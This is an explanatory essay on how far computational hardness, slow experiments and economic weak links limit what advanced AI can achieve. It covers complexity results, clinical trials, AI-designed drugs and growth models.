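The next day OpenAI settled the matching question for multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. OpenAI had already found a method whose steps grow roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, and now proved that no method can have a smaller exponent, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. This is a hard limit on how the work grows with *n*, but faster chips and better programming could still speed up the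 calculation.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had treated as a limit. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition involves three yes-or-no variables and needs at least one of them to have the right value. It held that any method must take at least 2^(ε*n*) steps for some fixed ε above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. The new methods have an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Hundreds of published results, perhaps thousands, had relied on the hypothesis.

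*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the refuted assumption with a weaker one from 1990, and most of those results survive with slightly smaller exponents. The weaker assumption excludes only running times with exponents as small as *n* raised to some fixed power below 1. For the shortest round trip between points on a flat map, the old assumption ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, and the weaker one still rules out any method whose exponent is *n* raised to a power even slightly below ½.

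No one can use the new methods in practice, either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version beats the best older methods only when there are more than 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. He also proves that no method in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Even in theory, the refutation doesn't automatically speed up every hard problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), one natural way to translate problems whose solutions must be connected into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same obstacle seems to apply to round trips, which must form a single loop.

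P versus NP was still open in early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations and reports no solution to P versus NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson was 97 per cent confident of this, lowered his estimate to 95 after the October refutation, and raised it to 96 when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture on 23 November.

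Experts have disagreed much more about when a proof might come. In June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow doubted in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that any person or machine would settle the question in his lifetime. A proof that P and NP differ has to rule out every possible fast method, including bizarre ones that do no searching, and he saw no workable approach. One reader replied that Turing's proof also rules out infinitely many programs, in a few lines. Another answered that this is easier when the programs may run for unlimited time. On 25 November, after the results on matrix multiplication, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

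A proof that P and NP differ would change little in practice, since engineers already plan as if they do. A proof that they are equal might not help much either, because a method that counts as fast in theory could still take *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input of size *n*. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer formerly at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026) that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

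### Counting through every key

Cryptographers want problems that stay hard, so they choose keys too long for anyone to guess. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose a machine only counts through them, without testing any, and erases one bit at each step. At Landauer's limit for room temperature, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the count takes about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use its whole output for about 3 × 10²² years, far longer than the five billion or so years the Sun has left.

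Colder surroundings would not help enough, since even at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, the total energy falls only a hundredfold. Reversible computing is a better way to reduce energy use. Each number in a count determines the one before it, so a reversible machine need not erase anything. But the energy in the machine would still limit how fast it could compute. To finish within a year, it would have to contain about 6 × 10³⁵ joules, the energy in 7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of matter, or about a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass.

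A quantum computer would need far fewer steps. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, or about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) for a 256-bit key. If each step erased one bit, the search would take only about as much energy as the world uses in fourteen hours. A real quantum computer would use far more energy to correct its errors.

Time is the more serious obstacle, because the steps must run mostly one after another. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 10²² years. Extra machines help only a little, since dividing the keys between a hundred machines makes the search only ten times faster. Finishing within a century would need about 10⁴⁰ machines. A 128-bit key is much weaker, needing about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take one such machine about 600 years and ten thousand machines about six.

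Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better than Grover's if all it can do is test keys. An attacker may be able to do more, because a cipher is a specific piece of mathematics and may have a flaw. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people thought. The flaws, which are in the mathematics itself, do not affect the newer standards that NIST designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The energy calculation covers only guessing keys, so it shows that a file is safe only if guessing is the best attack.

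### How much hardness matters

Some writers infer from this that advanced AI will be less powerful than people expect. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument from articles by the technology writer Ramez Naam and others. According to this argument, most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small cases. The best AI would then solve slightly larger cases than people do, earn slightly more from them and change little in the long run.

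Branwen finds each of these premises questionable or false. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice are often much easier. Researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, although both methods in the table fail at a hundred. A nearly perfect answer is often good enough, and by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots do not have to recognise their surroundings.

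His other main point is that small advantages add up. He compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would score 94 per cent in a single game, and he calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This treats every game as a win or a loss, though strong players often draw, so the figures are too precise. But small advantages do add up, and a company that plans its deliveries 1 per cent better than its rivals benefits every day.

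Some hard problems are easier to approximate than others. For stops on a flat map, a method that Sanjeev Arora published in 1996 finds a route within any chosen margin of error of the shortest, in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of stops. Other problems have no such method unless P equals NP. One is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and in October OpenAI proved that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes this and a more general result, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies the same kind of barrier for many optimisation problems. These results limit what a program can guarantee in every case, but it may do much better on the networks people actually have.

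Encryption is the hardest case for Branwen's argument. Cryptographers design ciphers so that typical keys are hard to find, and a key with even one wrong bit does not work. But he points out that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important things protecting a system. Someone who wants to read a file rarely has to break its cipher. American intelligence agencies, for example, have stolen keys, tampered with computers in the post and exploited software bugs.

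A commenter on the forum copy of *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that complexity is still "a decent heuristic" for difficulty, especially when it is measured for typical cases and approximate answers. That seems fair, since a problem that remains hard by that measure will probably be hard for an AI too. How much this matters depends on the goal.

Aaronson considers in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) whether any physical process could solve the hardest problems in NP quickly. One candidate is a soap film stretched between pegs, which pulls itself into a short network. He tried it with glass plates and soapy water, and the film sometimes settled on a network that was not the shortest. Another is to start a computer, fly away at close to the speed of light and return when it has finished, having aged only a few years. The energy this takes grows as fast as the length of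 the calculation. For the hundred stops in the table, a traveller who aged ten years while Held and Karp's method ran would need more than three months of the Sun's whole output for each kilogram of spacecraft, and each extra stop would double the energy needed.

Some imagined changes to physics, such as time travel, would make these problems easy. Aaronson suggests treating their difficulty as a physical principle, like the rule that nothing travels faster than light, and doubting theories that would violate it. The principle could be wrong, but every proposal he examines for getting around it either fails or relies on physics that nobody has observed.

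Aaronson's and Branwen's views are compatible, because Aaronson's principle concerns methods that must solve every case. Branwen quotes him making the same distinction. Aaronson wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than the ones evolution gave people.

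## How much can intelligence speed up science and medicine?

Much of the time it takes to develop a new medicine is spent waiting. Cells take days to grow, mice take weeks or months to show whether a tumour has shrunk, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. This problem differs from route planning or code-breaking because an algorithm cannot make a mouse age faster. How much a superintelligence could speed up medicine depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on whether better thinking can also shorten the waiting.

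### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, proposed using the economic idea of marginal returns to analyse this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people would achieve by adding intelligence while other inputs stay the same.

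The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can direct people and laboratory robots. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects five things to hold it back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
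- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do now.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits on speed, computation and much else.

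He considers only physical laws permanent. He expects the other four to limit intelligence at first, and intelligence to find more and more ways around them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals, or by designing a bigger accelerator and a less bureaucratic trial system. In the terms used earlier, he treats most of his list as bottlenecks rather than hard limits.

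From this he predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He imagines results including the end of most cancers, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The 5 to 10 years begin only once such an AI exists, which in 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still put it a few years away, though he calls all of these predictions guesswork.

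### What infinitely fast thinking would save

Suppose a share *p* of a project's time speeds up *k*-fold and the rest does not change. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to computers that share work among many processors.

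Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years and researchers spend four of them thinking, which includes reading, choosing a target, designing molecules and analysing results. They spend the other six growing cells, dosing animals, and recruiting and monitoring patients.

| Thinking is faster by a factor of | Length of programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
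| 100 | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| infinity | 6 years | 1.67 |

The 40 per cent is only an illustration, but whatever the share, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. In this example, even an infinitely fast machine would save only about five more months. For a whole programme to run ten times faster, intelligence would have to speed up the work that takes at least 90 per cent of its time.

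The remaining six years can shrink if somebody redesigns the waiting steps or runs them side by side. The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it that December. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days on the design, although it was that quick only because researchers had already spent years studying messenger RNA and related viruses. Companies saved far more time by starting each phase of testing before the last one had finished and by building production lines before they knew whether the vaccines worked, both of which meant risking money.

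### One project or a thousand

Amodei's forecast covers a whole field, while the formula applies to a single project. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. Many of these discoveries are independent, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

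If a thousand six-year projects run at once instead of a hundred, ten times as many finish every year, but the first result still arrives in year six. This explains two of Amodei's views that look inconsistent. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. He thinks that experiments involve an unavoidable delay, but that a huge number of them could run at the same time.

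The delay matters more for discoveries that build on one another. Two in a row, at six years each, would take twelve years, which is longer than the period Amodei's forecast covers. His forecast therefore requires much shorter steps, and he suggests that a drug that works really well could take about a year from start to finish, allowing for a few attempts.

Running ten projects at once takes ten times as many laboratories, animals and trial volunteers as running one, and copying an AI provides none of these. Robots might build the laboratories, but a rare disease with five hundred known patients cannot support ten large trials at the same time, even if an AI designs them.

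Parallel attempts make success more likely. Historically, about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market. With fifty candidates at once, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 98 per cent if their outcomes were independent. But outcomes are often linked. Many failed Alzheimer's drugs attacked the same protein, amyloid, so one mistaken idea could make them all fail.

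Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent, not slow experiments, limits the rate of big discoveries. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as poorly funded side projects, and some could have come years earlier. For example, biologists noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

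The CRISPR example supports Amodei only in part. The decisive clue came in 2003, when Francisco Mojica searched databases and found that some of the CRISPR sequences match the DNA of viruses. Those databases held very little viral DNA in the 1980s, so a genius then would have lacked the data. Other researchers still had to show by experiment that bacteria use the sequences as a defence. But journals repeatedly rejected Mojica's paper before one published it in 2005, which fits Amodei's complaint that science is slow to back promising ideas. Funding could also explain the repeat discoverers he points to, since a scientist who has made one big discovery finds it much easier to get money for the next.

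### How short could a clinical trial be?

Clinical trials account for most of the wait for a new drug, and Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need many patients to distinguish that from luck. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the benefit, so halving the benefit quadruples the number.

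A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. If a drug raises survival from 50 to 55 per cent, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement under the usual statistical standard. If the drug raises survival from 50 to 90 per cent, about 20 patients in each group are enough. A trial of 40 people is far quicker to recruit than one of 3,000.

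However, smaller trials do not make the outcome arrive any sooner. A trial that measures five-year survival must follow 40 patients for as long as it would follow 3,000. Small trials also miss rare harms, such as deaths from the drug described earlier, which kills one patient in 10,000.

Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. American regulators wanted manufacturers to follow at least half the volunteers for two months after the second dose, which came three or four weeks after the first. Even a trial that recruited everyone instantly would therefore have needed nearly three months. Amodei's timetable would have meant accepting less evidence about safety. That may have been the right choice when thousands of people were dying every day, but a smarter scientist could not have produced the missing weeks of evidence.

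The more ambitious way to shorten the wait is to measure an early change that predicts the outcome. A reliable blood test for the pace of ageing, for instance, would let researchers test an anti-ageing drug in months instead of decades, and Amodei thinks such a measure may be the most important thing the field lacks. Early measures can mislead, though. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted death. A trial published in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

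To confirm that an early measure can be trusted, researchers have to compare it with the real outcome at least once, which means waiting for that outcome to occur. They can save time by using old blood samples from people whose later lives are on record. Amodei concedes that his prediction of a doubled human lifespan within ten years might come true without scientists knowing it, because nobody would have lived long enough to prove it.

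### Is this "thinkism"?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, would say that even Amodei's geniuses need to run experiments. In a 2008 essay on his site The Technium, he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, and that no AI could reflect on past experiments and produce a working fusion reactor in a day. He returned to the subject in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

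Kelly accepts that AI should speed up discovery considerably but denies that discovery will be instant. His view is closer to Amodei's than the word "thinkism" suggests, since Amodei also rejects the idea that the world will be transformed in days. They differ on how much remains to be found in existing scientific results.

Kelly's position on that question has weakened somewhat. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he put the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that generates hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's explanation highest, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Penadés thought that having the idea at the start would have saved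 years. His laboratory would still have had to test it, and perhaps some of the other four.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the essay was too cautious. He said Amodei assumes a million AIs slightly cleverer than the best people for a decade, and gives no reason why they would not become far cleverer, faster and more numerous. If AI surpassed top human experts in 2027 and people chose to go as fast as possible, he expected energy production to grow more than ten-billionfold by 2035. That is more than 33 doublings in eight years, similar to the faster scenarios in Davidson and Hadshar's estimates for self-building factories. Other critics asked how Amodei could be sure the delays were unavoidable, when AI could soon apply more thought to a problem than civilisation has applied to anything.

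Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks the gains will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit the pace of progress. In another footnote, he says the pace he describes is probably near the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so his restraint may partly reflect his view of what people should want.

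In the formula, making the AI cleverer or faster raises *k*, which hardly matters after the first tenfold gain. Greenblatt's objection therefore holds only if greater intelligence also raises *p*, by replacing laboratory work with calculation. AlphaFold has already done this for protein structures. It predicts most of them in minutes, whereas finding one by X-ray crystallography could take months or years. An accurate simulation of the human body would do the same for much of a clinical trial.

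But AlphaFold could learn from protein shapes that biologists had already measured, and nobody has comparable records of what happens in living bodies over decades. More energy and robots would help collect such records, but following people for ten years would still take ten years. So Greenblatt is probably right that Amodei underrates how much could change in engineering, where machines can build and test at their own speed. His case is weaker for human diseases that develop slowly, unless simulation turns out to need much less data than it seems to.

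### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works forty hours a week, that is enough time to do about a fifth more work.

About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The formula predicts a growing backlog when only the early stages of research get faster. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The respondents came from online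 panels, so the survey may include too many AI enthusiasts.

A growing backlog of ideas can have some benefit. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year does better choosing from a hundred than from ten, provided it can tell which are promising. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as the central problem once ideas are plentiful, and suggests weighing how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. If one idea in ten is right, a laboratory that picks at random needs ten tests on average to find a right one. If AI raises the rate among the ideas tested to one in three, it needs three. Each experiment takes as long as before, but finding a right idea takes 70 per cent less time on average.

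Fields differ mainly in how they check results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof in minutes, while a biologist has to build a predicted protein and test it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that each field will speed up as far as it can automate its checking. In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions and built scenarios for each field. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the highest estimate is a sixteenfold gain in scientific output, but the gain with current technology is only about twofold even in computational fields, and laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. By the formula, a single line of research can run sixteen times faster only if at least 94 per cent of it speeds up. Anthropic sells Claude, so its highest estimate deserves some caution.

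Companies are trying to automate the laboratory as well. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that GPT-5 cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40 per cent by choosing experiments and learning from the results in an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, OpenAI describes how GPT-5 made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. Such a gain speeds up only one step of a project. If copying DNA takes a tenth of the project's time, even an instant method would speed up the whole by only 11 per cent. The greater benefit is probably that biologists can make larger collections of DNA variants and test them together.

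So far robots can run only certain experiments. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that these are mostly in chemistry, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. When the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, asked 300 leaders in spring 2026 where AI was delivering value, 54 per cent named regulatory paperwork and 1 per cent named the laboratory, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Paperwork also causes delays, so speeding it up helps more than it may sound.

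### From a protein that binds to a drug that works

In protein design, for example, calculation has replaced a great deal of laboratory work. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designers used to test enormous numbers of candidates to find one that attached. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed small proteins to bind five targets, working out their shapes by reasoning and writing code.

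In laboratory tests, 35 of the 322 candidate proteins (about 11 per cent) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Of these, 18 bound to one immune-system target and only one bound to another target, TrkA. GPT-6.2 relied on a specialised model to supply the amino-acid sequences and on others to help choose which candidates to make. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had higher reported success rates in 2023, though such rates depend on how strictly designers filter their candidates and what they count as binding.

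RFdiffusion's developers reported that about 19 per cent of the designs they tested bound their targets, roughly a hundred times the rate of their previous method. At the older rate, finding 35 binders would have taken about 18,000 tests. The new method saves a lot of testing at the start of a drug programme, but a drug must also reach the right tissue, avoid harming the rest of the body and change the course of the disease.

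Drugs designed or chosen with AI have been in human trials since 2020. The British company Exscientia found the first, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in about a year, rather than the more usual four or five. Its Japanese partner abandoned the drug after the first trial. BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed to beat a placebo in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels when longer follow-up did not confirm promising early results.

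The most encouraging well-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose both the drug's target and the molecule, and Insilico took about eighteen months to get from target to molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, compared with 20 millilitres less for those on the placebo. Each group had fewer than twenty people and the margins of error overlapped, so a larger trial is needed to establish whether the drug works.

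Each patient took rentosertib for only twelve weeks, but the first results came well over a year after the first dose. Finding suitable patients usually accounts for much of such a delay. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could shorten it, without changing how the drug works in the body, by searching medical records for people who qualify.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so it is debatable whether AI designed it. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in two large final-stage trials, which took about two years.

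The success rate of new drugs may eventually matter more than the speed of developing them. Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of AI-discovered drugs in 2024 and found that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with about half of all drugs historically. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had passed, against a historical rate of about 29 per cent. Ten drugs with the historical success rate would do at least that well by luck about one time in three. The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps people make better molecules, but phase 2 mostly tests whether they chose the right biological target.

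If 29 per cent of candidates pass phase 2, a company that tries them one after another needs about 3.4 attempts on average to get one through. At four years per attempt, that takes nearly fourteen years. Doubling the success rate to 58 per cent would save about seven years, whereas infinitely fast thinking saved four in the ten-year programme. An AI that understood disease well enough to choose the right targets could therefore shorten the search for a cure even if each trial took as long as it does today.

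## How far do bottlenecks limit economic growth?

Even infinitely fast thinking would shorten the ten-year drug programme by only four years, because the trials would take as long as before. Some economists expect the same problem to limit AI's effect on the whole economy. If software and legal advice became almost free but people still had to wire houses and look after patients by hand, total output would depend mainly on how fast wiring and nursing improved. Economists call essential tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

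Disagreement about weak links accounts for much of the gap between growth forecasts. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think 4 to 5 per cent growth is a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely. They dispute much higher forecasts. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30 per cent or more, which would double the economy in under three years.

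### The O-ring and the transistor

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the theory's simplest form, a product takes several steps and is worth something only if every step succeeds. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, the whole succeeds 41 per cent of the time, and perfecting the other nineteen would raise that only to 50 per cent.

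In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford growth economist Chad Jones (2026) applies this idea to computers. He notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?*, Jones adds that electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived without changing America's long-run growth rate, though they may have kept it from falling.

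Spending on computers supports the view that more computing can't easily make up for less of everything else. The share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, although the amount of computing kept growing enormously. If substitution were easy, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. These figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres, which may have raised the share again.

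Jobs have weak links too. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones says this is because they do more than read scans. If a machine takes over three quarters of a job, the worker has more time for the remaining quarter and may become more valuable. If it takes over the whole job, as Jones expects for Uber drivers, wages fall.

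### When part of the work becomes free

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they do not switch at all. A carmaker, for example, fits four wheels to each car however cheap wheels become. At σ = 1 the switch exactly offsets the fall in price, so the share of spending on each input stays the same. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending, as has happened with computers.

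Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of all costs become free, and that the workers and machines that used to do them move to other tasks. For σ below 1, the gain follows in four steps:

1. In the standard model, the cost *P* of a unit of output satisfies *P*^(1−σ) = the sum over all tasks of *a* × *p*^(1−σ), where *p* is a task's price and *a* its importance. A task's share of total cost is its term divided by the whole sum.
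2. When a task becomes free, its price is zero and its term disappears. The sum falls to (1 − *s*) times what it was.
3. The cost of a unit of output therefore falls to (1 − *s*)^(1/(1−σ)) times what it was.
4. The same workers and machines can now produce more by the inverse of that factor:

output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ near 0, this becomes 1/(1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's law for the case where part of a project becomes infinitely fast.

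*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a similar formula with a smaller exponent, σ/(1−σ), because it assumes that no workers or machines move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved, each remaining task would get 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour and machinery, and the two formulas differ by that factor.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Do workers and machines move? | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
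|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 5% | No | 1 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 90% | Yes | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 90% | No | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |

Programmers cannot quickly become nurses, so the smaller figures fit the short run. Over twenty years, people who would have become programmers will train for something else, so the larger figures fit better. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, they find that output rises by only about 18 per cent. If the people who did that work moved to other tasks, it would rise by 78 per cent. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, so making it free would add about 1 per cent to output if nobody moved and 3 per cent if everybody did.

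If σ is above 1, weak links disappear, because enough of one thing can replace any other. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a forum post, describes how much the choice of σ can change a forecast. Matthew Barnett used an AI model to sort tasks and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. If AI multiplied the remote workforce by a thousand, output would grow 300-fold with σ at 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold with σ at 0.5. Barnett took the value of 10 from how readily offices switched to remote work during the pandemic. That is poor evidence for a high σ, because replacing a meeting with a video call is another way of doing the same task, whereas a hospital short of nurses would need other tasks to make up for nursing.

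Weak links also make failures very damaging. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports that in the Jones–Tonetti model a tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1 per cent of the economy raises output by less than 1 per cent, but a tenfold loss on the same tasks cuts output by 68 per cent at first. The loss is so large because the rest of the economy in the model cannot work around the failed tasks. Real firms usually can, though slowly. When Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November 2026, crews did the calculations by hand and the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights. The 68 per cent fall assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2. If σ were 0.3, output would fall by 39 per cent.

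### How much past growth came from automation?

Before simulating the future of automation, Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, wanted to know how much it had contributed to growth. They have revised their paper several times and warn that the numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the latest version on 23 November 2026. The March version explains the model and calibration in detail.

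In this model, production requires every task on a fixed list, such as tilling the soil. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Both improve over time, usually at different speeds, and once a firm has switched a task to machines it does not switch back. The March version sets σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily machines replace workers overall range from about 0.3 to 0.7. σ should be lower than these estimates because they include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines.

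Switching a task to machines adds nothing to growth at the moment it happens. A firm switches when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so at that point it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

No official statistics record how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

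They then worked out how fast people and machines had improved:

1. Labour-augmenting productivity, a measure close to output per worker, grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. As machines took over tasks, the same workforce concentrated on fewer of them. In the model this adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year, which explains all the growth in step 1.
3. Improvement in people's own abilities at given tasks, together with all other sources, therefore comes to about −0.1 per cent a year.
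4. Total productivity, which allows for machines as well as workers, grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Machines received 35 per cent of income, so to account for the rest they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The near-zero figure for people is less surprising given that official statistics already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti suggest that today's graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

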